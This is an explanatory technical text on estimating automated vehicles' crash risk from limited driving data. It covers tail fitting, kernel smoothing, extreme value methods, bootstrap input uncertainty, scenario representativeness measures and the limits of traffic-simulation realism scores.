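The scenario generator's inputs include the gaps that drivers leave, how often cars cut in, and how long missed detections last, all of which must be estimated from recordings. Recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful, but few capture the extreme encounters in which a car is likely to crash. The evaluator usually picks a family of distributions (a formula with a few adjustable parameters), fits the parameters to all the recordings, and relies on the formula where there is little or no data.

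### The choice of family

Two families of distributions can give similar probabilities for ordinary events and very different probabilities for extreme ones. The normal distribution and the Laplace distribution, which consists of two exponential curves placed back to back, can have the same mean and variance. The table gives the probability that a value drawn from each exceeds the mean by more than a given number of standard deviations.

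| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 12% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 7.2 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 175 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 2.9 in 10 million | 4.2 in 10,000 |

If the system under test fails only beyond five standard deviations, the Laplace distribution gives a failure probability almost 1,500 times as high as the normal distribution does. Among 1,000 records, an evaluator should expect about one value beyond three standard deviations if the distribution is normal and about seven if it is Laplace, a difference that can help tell the two apart. Beyond five standard deviations, the expected number is less than a half in both cases, which is too few to distinguish them.

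The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the records most probable, by maximising the sum of $\log p(x_i \mid \theta)$ over all records $x_i$. Each record contributes one term, so thousands of uneventful cut-ins largely determine the result, while the few dangerous ones that matter most for a safety evaluation have little influence.

Suppose that 99 per cent of cut-ins come from careful drivers and 1 per cent from reckless ones. The reciprocal of the time to collision follows an exponential distribution for each group, with a mean of 0.1 per second for careful drivers and 0.3 per second for reckless ones. An evaluator who does not know about the two groups fits a single exponential distribution by maximum likelihood, which sets the mean to the average of all the records, 0.102 per second. The fit is close for ordinary cut-ins, with 14.1 per cent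 predicted to fall below 5 seconds to collision and a true share of 13.9 per cent. Below 1 second, however, it predicts 55 cut-ins per million when the true number is about 400. Collecting more data would not help, because the estimated mean would converge to 0.102 per second.

### Fitting the tail separately

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, raised this objection to the single distributions that Zhao and colleagues had fitted to the Michigan cut-ins. They divided the range of each variable at chosen cut points $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ and fitted a separate bounded distribution to each interval:

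$$p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i\, f_i(x \mid \gamma_{i-1} \le x < \gamma_i)$$

The weight $\pi_i$ is the share of records that fall in interval $i$, and only those records affect the shape of $f_i$, so records of ordinary driving do not affect the slope of the curve in the tail.

In the example with reckless drivers, an evaluator could split the range at 2 seconds to collision and fit a second exponential curve to the cut-ins below that. With plenty of data, this raises the predicted number of cut-ins below 1 second from 55 to about 270 per million, two thirds of the true value. Splitting at a shorter time would give a better estimate but leave fewer records to fit, and even at 2 seconds only about 9 cut-ins in every 1,000 fall below the split.

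Huang and colleagues used the same database of 403,581 lane changes. They modelled the reciprocal of the gap with three exponential pieces. They modelled the reciprocal of the time to collision with a mixture of two normal curves for the bulk of the data and an exponential curve for the tail. The new model had 18 parameters instead of 4.

Huang and colleagues found that the piecewise model fit the data better than the single model but gave a similar crash probability once they had run enough simulations. They report only one crash estimate, 7.4 crashes per 10 million lane changes, with an 80 per cent confidence interval from 7.0 to 7.8. The piecewise model took fewer simulation runs to reach the same precision, 7,840 on average instead of 12,320, because the proposal distribution for importance sampling was built from the same pieces and could concentrate more closely on crashes. Plain Monte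 Carlo would have needed about 55 million runs.

These results do not show that the tail fit is unimportant. For the reciprocal of the gap, adding a third piece improved the fit to the bulk of the data but left the tail unchanged, so that change gave the two estimates little reason to differ. A simulated crash rate also cannot show which model is more accurate, since nobody knows the true rate. The simulated rate is only about a ninth of the roughly 7 crashes per million closing cut-ins implied by the mileage that Zhao and colleagues reported. The piecewise fit cannot explain this difference, because the single distributions gave the same low rate in the 2017 comparison. Something else must differ between the two studies, perhaps the simulated car.

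Cutting the range also makes the fitted curve for time to collision jump at the cut point, as Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016) note in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, an earlier version of the work. Two almost identical cut-ins on either side of that point therefore receive noticeably different probabilities, for reasons unrelated to traffic.

### Smoothing the records

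Kernel density estimation avoids choosing a formula for the whole distribution. It places a small bell-shaped curve on every record and averages the curves:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $d$ the number of parameters that describe a scenario, $K$ the bell curve and $h$ its width, called the bandwidth. A small $h$ produces a spike at each record, and a large $h$ smooths out detail in the data. For a single variable, *How Much Data is Enough?* (2017), a study of driving behaviour, uses the rule $h = 1.06\,\hat\sigma\, n^{-1/5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the records. This rule makes the curves wider when there are fewer records.

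Wide bell curves make the tails of the estimate too heavy. On average, the estimate equals the true distribution blurred by the bell curve, so its variance is too large by $h^2$. If the true distribution is normal, the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is 2.9 in 10 million. Under the rule above, a kernel estimate gives about 5 in 10 million from 2,916 records and about 11 in 10 million from 292. The problem grows with the number of parameters, $d$. The exponent in the general form of the rule is $-1/(d+4)$, so with more parameters the bandwidth narrows more slowly as data is added. With four parameters, ten times as much data narrows it by only a quarter.

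de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, measured how much the smoothing method can matter. They took 2,916 cut-ins that a drone had filmed on German motorways and described each by four numbers: the speeds of the two cars, the sideways speed of the one changing lane, and the distance between them. They fitted the data once with kernels and once with a normalizing flow, a neural network that bends a normal distribution into the shape of the data through a series of reversible steps. They then simulated a rule-based driver model in scenarios from each fitted distribution, using 10,000 importance-sampling runs, and repeated the whole experiment 50 times for each amount of data.

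The kernel estimate gave a collision probability roughly 40 times that from the flow, although both used the same records, simulated driver and simulator. On records that de Gelder and colleagues held out from the fitting, the flow usually assigned higher probability than the kernels, which normally indicates a better fit. On the most extreme of these records, the kernels did better when the fit used 40 per cent of the data or less, and about equally well with more. De Gelder and colleagues could not determine which estimate is better because they had no true collision rate to compare with. They suspect that kernels put too much probability in the tails and mention that flows may put too little. If both are true, the true collision probability lies between the two estimates.

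When de Gelder and colleagues used all the data, their 50 repeated kernel estimates were almost identical because fitting kernels involves no randomness. Repeating the calculation would therefore not have exposed the disagreement, and an evaluator who had tried only that method could easily have mistaken the consistency for accuracy.

### Extrapolating from the largest values

Extreme value theory offers a more principled way to continue a tail past the data. In its peaks-over-threshold form, the evaluator chooses a high threshold $u$, keeps only the records beyond it, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. For most common distributions, these excesses approach that shape as the threshold rises, whatever the bulk of the data looks like. The estimated chance of exceeding some more extreme level $z$ is

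$$P(X > z) \approx \zeta_u \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{z-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\zeta_u$ is the share of records beyond the threshold, $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. When $\xi$ is zero, the tail is exponential. A positive value gives a heavier tail, and a negative one gives a tail that stops at a finite limit.

An evaluator can use this for the tail of a scenario parameter, such as the reciprocal of the gap. Traffic researchers also apply it directly to near misses. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits the distribution to the time to collision with its sign reversed, so that larger values are more dangerous and a value of zero or above is a crash. The fitted tail then gives a crash probability even if the data contain no crash. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*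 (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who calculated times to collision from automated vehicles' perception data and used extreme value models to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The estimated crash rate depends heavily on the shape parameter $\xi$, which is hard to estimate from limited data. Suppose that 1 per cent of cut-ins have a time to collision below 2 seconds, and that the excesses below this threshold have a scale of 0.4 seconds. A crash is an excess of 2 seconds. With $\xi = 0$, the formula gives 67 crashes per million cut-ins. With $\xi = 0.2$ it gives about 310, and with $\xi = -0.2$ it gives none, because the tail ends at the point of collision. If the evaluator has 100 records beyond the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so the data would be compatible with all three values. In a real fit, the estimated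 scale tends to fall when the shape rises, which narrows the range somewhat. A lower threshold would supply more records, but it would also include more ordinary driving in the data used to fit the tail.

Peaks-over-threshold fitting also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. But a driver who pulls in tightly while watching the mirror produces many short times to collision and rarely crashes, while a driver who has not seen the other car may crash without producing milder cases in the data. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), which applies extreme value theory to overtaking, interprets its collision formula more modestly, as approximately the probability that the safety measure comes as close to zero as the most extreme value observed.

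Real tails may also depart from the generalized Pareto shape at any threshold the data can support. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, found that fitting a generalized Pareto tail helped but could introduce bias for this reason. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed many methods for reducing road testing, including extreme value analysis. They judged that all had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

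### The bootstrap

Even if the family is right, the fitted parameters would have come out differently if the recording cars had driven in a different month. The resulting uncertainty in the risk estimate is called input uncertainty. Simulation uncertainty is the separate error that comes from running a finite number of scenarios. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, split the variance of the estimated failure probability $\hat P$ into these two parts:

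$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\theta}\big(E[\hat P \mid \hat\theta]\big)}_{\text{input uncertainty}} + \underbrace{E_{\hat\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat P \mid \hat\theta)\big]}_{\text{simulation uncertainty}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ denotes the parameters fitted to the data. Running more simulations shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, and an ordinary simulation interval includes only the second.

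The bootstrap estimates the first term by imitating the collection of new data. Huang and colleagues combined it with likelihood ratios so that it needs no extra simulation:

1. Fit the chosen family to the $n$ records to get $\hat\theta$.
2. Estimate the failure probability by importance sampling from a proposal $q(x)$, with $p(x \mid \hat\theta)$ as the assumed distribution. Store the $N$ simulated scenarios $x_i$ and their outcomes.
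3. Draw $n$ records at random from the original $n$, putting each one back after drawing it. Some records will appear several times and others not at all. Fit the family to this new set to get $\hat\theta^{\,b}$.
4. Calculate the failure probability that the new parameters imply, using the stored runs:

$$\hat P^{\,b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i \mid \hat\theta^{\,b})}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \in F\}$$

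5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000, and sort the results. The 25th lowest and 25th highest mark the ends of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

The stored outcomes remain valid, because new parameters change only the weights. With 10,000 runs per set of parameters and 1,000 repetitions, rerunning the simulations for each new set would take 10 million runs.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example with one short gap per thousand cut-ins, 100 simulated crashes gave an estimate of 20 in a million, with a 95 per cent interval of about 16 to 24 from simulation error alone. Suppose the rate of one in a thousand came from 5 short gaps among 5,000 recorded cut-ins. When the evaluator redraws the 5,000 records, the number of short gaps usually falls between 1 and 10. The same 100 crashes then give estimates from 4 to 40 in a million, a range that better reflects the uncertainty.

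Reweighting gives erratic intervals when a redrawn data set moves probability into a region where the proposal rarely draws, because a few runs then receive enormous weights. Huang and colleagues regard this as a sign that the fitted model was unreliable in the first place. With very small data sets, the intervals can also contain the true parameter less often than intended. Huang and colleagues tested three ways of producing the new parameters on an exponential distribution with 10 records. Redrawing the records gave intervals that contained the true parameter 85 per cent of the time instead of the intended 95. Generating artificial records from the fitted distribution raised this to 92 per cent, and drawing the parameters from a normal approximation fell between the two. With 100 records, all three came close to 95 per cent.

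### How much intervals miss when they ignore the data

Huang and colleagues checked the procedure on a problem with a known answer, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 5. They treated the mean and standard deviation as unknown, estimated both from simulated records, and built confidence intervals with and without accounting for input uncertainty. They repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value of 2.9 in 10 million.

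| Records | Simulation uncertainty only: intervals containing the truth | Average width, per 10 million | With the bootstrap: intervals containing the truth | Average width, per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.8 | 94.3% | 133 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 0.3 | 94.4% | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 0.3 | 94.9% | 2.2 |

With 100 records, the 95 per cent intervals that ignored input uncertainty contained the true value less than 2 per cent of the time. Overestimating the standard deviation by 5 per cent more than triples the estimated tail probability, and with 100 records the standard deviation is typically off by 7 per cent. The bootstrap intervals are reliable but wide. Their average width is 46 times the probability being estimated with 100 records, and still about three quarters of it with 10,000. These results are close to a best case, because the fitted family was the correct one.

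Huang and colleagues then applied the method to cut-ins at about 30 metres per second, for which the Michigan database held 12,304 lane changes. They fitted exponential distributions to the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, and used up to 100,000 simulation runs to estimate the crash probability. The upper end of the confidence interval was about 1.5 times as high when the interval included input uncertainty as when it reflected simulation error alone. Adding runs kept narrowing the simulation-only interval but had no lasting effect on the one that included input uncertainty. The factor of 1.5 is modest compared with the results in the table, as one would expect with more than 12,000 records and only one parameter per distribution.

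### A case study with 63 hours of data

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, carried the calculation through to a risk per hour of driving. Twenty experienced drivers each drove the same 50-kilometre route six times in one instrumented car, which produced 63 hours of data. From these, de Gelder and Op den Camp extracted three types of scenario: the vehicle ahead brakes, another vehicle cuts in, or the car approaches a slower vehicle. They fitted the parameters of each type with kernels, simulated an adaptive cruise control system 10,000 times per type with importance sampling, and bootstrapped the data 1,000 times by reweighting the stored runs.

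| Scenario type | Recorded | Per hour | Crash probability | Uncertainty from the data | Uncertainty from the simulation | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 | 0.0073 | 0.0015 | 0.00013 | 0.151 ± 0.033 |
| Cut-in | 297 | 4.7 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 | 0.00009 | 0.0089 ± 0.0066 |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 291 | 4.6 | 0.0092 | 0.0051 | 0.00013 | 0.0425 ± 0.0236 |

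All uncertainties in the table are standard deviations. The crash rates are very high because the controller was simple and the simulation had no human driver to take over.

The uncertainty from the data was between 11 and 38 times that from the simulation, so extra simulation runs would have been wasted. The exposure was also uncertain, since the number of scenarios varied from hour to hour. To combine the two sources, de Gelder and Op den Camp used the formula for the variance of a product:

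$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{risk}) = m^2 s_P^2 + P^2 s_m^2 + s_m^2 s_P^2$$

Here $m$ is the exposure, $P$ the crash probability, and $s_m$ and $s_P$ their standard deviations. The first term, which reflects the uncertainty in the crash probability, made up 93 per cent of the total for braking vehicles and 97 to 98 per cent for the other two types. An evaluator can fairly quickly measure how often cut-ins happen, but needs much longer to learn how severe the worst ones are.

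The standard deviation of the cut-in risk is 75 per cent of the estimate. If it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the driving time, reducing it to 10 per cent of the estimate would take about 3,500 hours. A safer system would need more driving, because its crashes would lie further out in the tail, where records are even rarer.

A single record visibly shifted the estimated risk. Shortly before the 37th hour of data, the car was driving at 27.9 metres per second and came up behind a vehicle doing 11.5. De Gelder and Op den Camp plotted the estimated risk against the hours of data used, and the curve for slower vehicles showed a small peak at that point because the new record had changed the tail of the fitted distribution. An evaluator who had stopped after 36 hours could not have produced this record by resampling the earlier ones.

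The estimated crash probabilities also tended to fall as de Gelder and Op den Camp used more data. They attribute this to the bandwidth, which is wider when there are fewer records and so fattens the tails, where crashes occur. The formulas for combining the uncertainties assume unbiased estimates, but the downward drift suggests that the estimates from less data were too high on average. The bootstrap does not correct this bias, because it measures only the scatter between data sets. This bias overstates the risk, but a distribution family with tails that are too thin would make the system look safer than it is.

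### Errors that the bootstrap cannot reveal

Every repetition of a bootstrap fits the same family of distributions, so the resulting interval does not reflect the error from choosing the wrong family. Suppose an evaluator fits a normal distribution to 10,000 records from a Laplace distribution. The fitted mean and standard deviation will be close to correct. But the bootstrap interval for the probability of exceeding the mean by five standard deviations will typically end well below one in a million, when the true probability is 4.2 in 10,000.

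Huang and colleagues state in the 2019 paper that their method assumes the chosen family contains the true distribution. For the 2019 cut-in study, they modelled the reciprocal of the gap with an exponential distribution, whereas Zhao's team had compared 17 common families on data from the same project and chosen a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution for that variable. The factor of 1.5 in the 2019 study therefore accounts for uncertainty in the exponential's parameter but not for uncertainty about whether an exponential is the right family.

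Drawing scenarios directly from the records instead of from a fitted formula does not solve the problem, because the records contain nothing more extreme than the largest recorded value. In experiments, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated the chance that the sum of several random quantities exceeds a high level, which is similar to a position error that builds up over several time steps. An extreme sum of light-tailed quantities usually comes from many moderately large values, which the records contain, while an extreme sum of heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one enormous value, which the records probably lack. For a sum of ten quantities and a target probability of about 1 in 100,000, a million heavy-tailed records gave estimates about as good as 1,000 light-tailed ones. With fewer heavy-tailed records, the estimates were nearly always too low.

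In the heavy-tailed cases, the bootstrap also severely understated the uncertainty, even when the number of records approached the inverse of the target probability. Huang and colleagues concluded that the most dependable remedy was to collect many more records than that, which would mean several million recorded cut-ins for a crash probability of one in a million per cut-in. They also found that a standard estimate of how heavy the tail is could show in advance when the bootstrap would be unreliable.

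The most extreme case is an event with no records. If one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a very short gap, there is a 61 per cent chance that 5,000 recordings will contain none. A bootstrap that redraws those recordings then gives a frequency of zero every time, so its interval has zero width. A better bound comes from the rule that an event absent from $n$ independent trials has a probability below about $3/n$, with 95 per cent confidence. For 5,000 recordings, the limit is about 6 very short gaps in 10,000 cut-ins. If the car crashes in 2 per cent of them, the crash risk could be as high as 12 per million cut-ins.

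The evaluator can apply this rule only to events they have thought of. De Gelder and Op den Camp limit their method to variation within the scenario types they already know. Their drivers covered one route, and a scenario type that never occurred on it, such as a car coming the wrong way down a motorway, would have an exposure of zero in every redrawn data set.

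## Comparing generated scenarios with the conditions of use

An evaluator can find out what the fitting data lacked by comparing the generator's scenarios with separate recordings from the conditions where the system will operate. Engineers call the closeness of this match representativeness. The comparison involves only the evaluation's inputs, so the evaluator can make it before running the system under test.

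### Steps of the comparison

1. Choose the features to compare, such as speed, gap and time to collision for a cut-in, or weather and road type for a whole trip. Include combinations of features. If 10 per cent of real cut-ins happen in dense traffic, 10 per cent leave a short gap and 6 per cent do both, a generator that draws the two features independently matches each one perfectly but produces both together in only 1 per cent of cut-ins.
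2. Collect reference recordings that played no part in fitting the generator.
3. Choose a distance, meaning a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.
4. Test whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. One way is to pool the recorded and generated scenarios, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the distance between the groups. If the actual distance exceeds 950 of 1,000 such results, chance is an unlikely explanation.
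5. Repeat the comparison for dangerous scenarios alone, for example cut-ins with less than 2 seconds to collision.

The result of the fourth step depends heavily on the amount of data. With 50 recordings, even a poor generator will usually pass, and with millions, a good one will fail because of some harmless difference. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how large a distance would matter, and report the distance itself.

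### Three distances

Let $r(x)$ be the real distribution and $p(x)$, as before, the one that the generator produces. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_x r(x)\,\ln\frac{r(x)}{p(x)}$$

For each scenario, it takes the logarithm of how much more probable the scenario is in reality than in the generator, and averages this over real scenarios. The chi-square divergence squares the differences instead:

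$$\chi^2(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_x \frac{\big(r(x)-p(x)\big)^2}{p(x)}$$

Dividing by $p(x)$ makes it grow quickly when the generator gives too little probability to something that really happens.

The Wasserstein distance treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other:

$$W(r,p)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{x,y}\gamma(x,y)\,|x-y|$$

Here $\gamma(x,y)$ is the amount of probability moved from $x$ to $y$. The amounts leaving each $x$ must add up to $r(x)$, and the amounts arriving at each $y$ must add up to $p(y)$.

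In the following example, every cut-in leaves one of three gaps. The car crashes in 2 per cent of cut-ins at 5 metres and never at the longer gaps.

| | Reality | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 60 metres | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Gap of 30 metres | 49.9% | 49.99% | 39.9% |
| Gap of 5 metres | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Crashes per million cut-ins | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence from reality | – | 0.0014 | 0.020 |
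| Chi-square divergence from reality | – | 0.0081 | 0.042 |
| Wasserstein distance from reality | – | 0.02 m | 3 m |

Generator A matches 99.9 per cent of driving and is closer to reality than generator B on all three distance measures. But A understates the crash risk by a factor of ten, while B gives exactly the right risk because all its errors are in gaps that the car handles safely.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence does not reveal A's error because it weights each scenario by its real frequency, which gives the 5-metre gaps a weight of only a thousandth. Maximum-likelihood fitting minimises the same divergence on the recordings, so a check that uses it gives rare events as little weight as the fit did. The order of the two distributions also matters. If a generator never produced a 5-metre gap, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)$ would be infinite, but $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r)$, which averages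 over generated scenarios, would be only 0.001.

The chi-square divergence is the most sensitive of the three to A's error, but it is unstable. If the generator gives a class a probability of one in a million and one of 1,000 recordings falls in it, that recording alone adds about 1 to the divergence, more than 20 times B's total, even though it might be a sensor fault. Both divergences also ignore what the classes mean, so changing "60 metres" to "6 metres" in the table would not affect either.

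The Wasserstein distance accounts for how much the gaps differ in size. But it gives a change from 31 to 30 metres the same weight as a change from 6 to 5, although only the second is likely to cause a crash. With several features, the evaluator also has to decide how many metres of gap count as much as one metre per second of speed.

With enough recordings, looking at the dangerous region separately would reveal the error in generator A, which produces one gap of 5 metres in 10,000 cut-ins when the real rate is one in 1,000. Among 1,000 recorded cut-ins, the evaluator should expect one such gap, but there would be nearly a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one even if A were correct. Among 10,000, the evaluator should expect ten, compared with one if A were correct, and the difference would be clear.

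### Generators that copy their data

A generator that only replays its training recordings looks excellent beside those same recordings. To detect this, de Gelder (2022), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, compares the generated scenarios with both the training set and a held-out test set:

$$M = W(\text{test},\text{generated}) + \beta\,\big[W(\text{test},\text{generated}) - W(\text{training},\text{generated})\big]$$

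The term in brackets is a penalty, which is large when the generated scenarios are much closer to the training data than to the test data. A lower $M$ is better.

De Gelder applied the measure to 1,150 braking scenarios and 289 cut-ins from the 63 hours of driving described in the previous section, using 80 per cent of each for training. For braking, replaying the training records and sampling from a smooth distribution over four parameters gave about the same Wasserstein distance to the test data. With the penalty, replay scored 0.97 and the smooth generator 0.84. De Gelder then repeated the experiment with an artificial distribution treated as the true one, and drew 10,000 test scenarios from it. For cut-ins, adding the penalty raised the correlation between the small-sample measure and the distance to this large test set from 0.82 to 0.99. However, because the artificial distribution came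 from de Gelder's own generating method, the experiment favours that method over replay.

The measure still describes typical scenarios. De Gelder's generator smooths the acceleration curves, which preserves the average braking but may lose details such as a brief, hard press of the brake pedal. De Gelder also warns that if the recordings contain no emergency braking or reckless cut-ins, the generator is unlikely to produce them, even with importance sampling.

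### Treating the reference data as uncertain

The reference recordings are themselves a limited sample of real use. Representativeness therefore comes out as a range of values in the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*. They divide the operating conditions into categories, such as "rain, urban road, night", and estimate the real share of each category $k$ as

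$$\hat\theta_k=\frac{n_0\,y_k+c_k}{n_0+n}$$

Here $c_k$ is the number of operational records in the category, out of $n$ records, and $y_k$ is the share that the analyst expected beforehand, from traffic surveys or expert judgement. The weight given to this expectation, measured in records, is $n_0$. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range of values for $n_0$. If 2 of 40 records fall in a category where the analyst expected 10 per cent, the estimated share is 5.6 per cent for $n_0 = 5$ and 6.7 per cent for $n_0 = 20$.

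They then measure how far the test scenarios are from these estimates. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares in each category. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of categories. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of both distributions from their midpoint, so it stays finite even when a category is empty in one distribution.

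Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example with five two-valued factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which make 32 categories. They generated 1,600 test scenarios and deliberately made bad weather, urban roads, night, heavy traffic and low speeds more common, with multipliers between 1.15 and 1.4. With $n_0$ between 5 and 20, the total variation distance ranged from 0.0011 to 0.0045 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeded 0.00004. They conclude that the test scenarios are highly representative.

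This agreement is probably an artefact of the example. The distance roughly doubles whenever $n_0$ doubles, as it would if the operational counts had the same proportions as the test scenarios and the two differed only because of the prior expectation. Based on the published proportions and multipliers, the total variation distance between the test scenarios and the prior expectation is about 0.11, nearly 50 times the 0.0023 reported for $n_0=10$. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it is not evidence that a deliberately distorted set of scenarios represents real use.

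The range is also too narrow because it reflects different values of $n_0$ but not the sampling error in the estimated shares. In the case with 2 of 40 records, the range is about 1 percentage point wide, while the standard deviation of the estimate with $n_0=5$ is 3.4 points. An evaluator can correct this by drawing many plausible sets of shares from the full posterior distribution and calculating the distance for each set. Even a true distance of 0.0045 would allow the probability of some group of conditions to be wrong by 4,500 in a million, which is 225 times the crash risk in the cut-in example.

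### Synthetic collisions and collision records

Another way to judge a generator is to compare the collisions it produces with real ones. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, in *Synthetic vs. Real*, did this for DeepScenario, a public set of scenarios in which search algorithms looked for situations where the open-source Apollo driving system would crash in a simulator. They used 1,049 of its 1,050 collisions on a map of San Francisco. For real collisions, they took the 603 reports that autonomous vehicle manufacturers had submitted to California's Department of Motor Vehicles by June 2023. They removed those that were hard to read or in which a person was driving, which left 282.

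They compared five attributes that both sources provide: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. The table gives some of the results.

| Share of collisions | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Side swipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

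The total variation distance between the two mixes of collision types is 0.29, which is large. But Song and colleagues also turned each collision into a list of numbers and measured the straight-line distance between individual collisions, ignoring how often each combination of attributes occurred. Of the 24 distinct combinations in DeepScenario, 17 exactly matched one of the 40 in the California data, and the other seven were close to real ones. On this measure, they judged the synthetic collisions similar to the real ones.

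This similarity means little because the attributes are so coarse. A rear-end collision on a dry road in clear daylight could be a bump at walking pace or a crash at motorway speed. Song and colleagues could not extract the vehicles' manoeuvres, partly because the maker of the simulator had stopped supporting it. They recommend including speeds, positions and manoeuvres in future comparisons.

Comparing only collisions also leaves out the crash rate, since neither the California reports nor DeepScenario gives the number of similar encounters that ended safely. Whether a scenario ends in a collision depends on the car as well as the traffic, and the reports cover several companies' cars, while DeepScenario tests only Apollo. Song and colleagues note that it rained on 18.6 per cent of days in San Francisco in 2023 but during 5 per cent of the collisions. They cannot tell whether rain had little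 effect or companies tested less in the rain, so they ask companies to publish when and where they test.

DeepScenario's even split between sun and rain is acceptable in a tool for finding failures, and the tool did find collisions with pedestrians in the rain, which the California reports do not contain. The split is an error only if someone reads its percentages as natural frequencies. The conditions missing from DeepScenario matter more, because the search could not find failures in them. Its first author told Song and colleagues that the simulator could not represent snow or roadworks.

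### Scoring the realism of traffic agents

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the most widely used comparison of simulated road users with reality. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, a model receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, and must produce 32 different versions of the next 8 seconds for every road user, including the autonomous car.

Each recorded scene has only one real continuation, so nobody can compare the full distributions directly. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) explains the solution: for each feature, the organisers build a histogram from the 32 simulated versions and look up the probability that it gives to what really happened. The features fall into three groups:

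- motion: speed, acceleration, and their angular equivalents;
- interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision;
- the map: leaving the road, distance to its edge, and, since 2025, running a red light.

A weighted average of the resulting likelihoods gives a score between 0 and 1, with extra weight on collisions.

Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because people act differently in the same situation. If 70 per cent of drivers at a junction wait and 30 per cent go, a simulator that reproduces these proportions gives the recorded outcome an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

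According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. For the 2025 version of the score, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a version of SMART fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, and 0.7200 for VBD. SMART-R1 scores 0.92 on the map features, 0.81 on interaction and only 0.49 on motion. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives 0.7852 for another model, TrajTok, so the leading models are nearly tied. For the 2024 version, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a traditional rule-based traffic simulator.

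### Realism scores and crash rates

A high score does not show that a simulator has the right collision rate. Suppose that one recorded scene in 10,000 contains a real collision, and that the collision part of the score is the average probability given to the recorded outcome. A simulator with the correct collision rate then scores 0.9998, one with ten times too many collisions scores 0.9989, and one with no collisions scores 0.9999. The differences are tiny, and the simulator with no collisions scores highest. Also, 32 simulated versions are too few to measure a probability much below 3 per cent in any one scene.

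The available experiments also suggest that more realistic driving models are not always safer. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755. But it collided more often than agents that scored 0.725 and had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The comparison does not show whether either model crashes as often as people do. Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that CATK scored higher than SMART on realism but reacted no better to an unfamiliar car.

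Errors in the recordings can lower the scores of safer agents. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a recording in which sensor noise makes a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road. Agents that avoided the edge received a much lower score than those that sometimes hit it. A manual review found such cases in about 6 per cent of the validation scenes.

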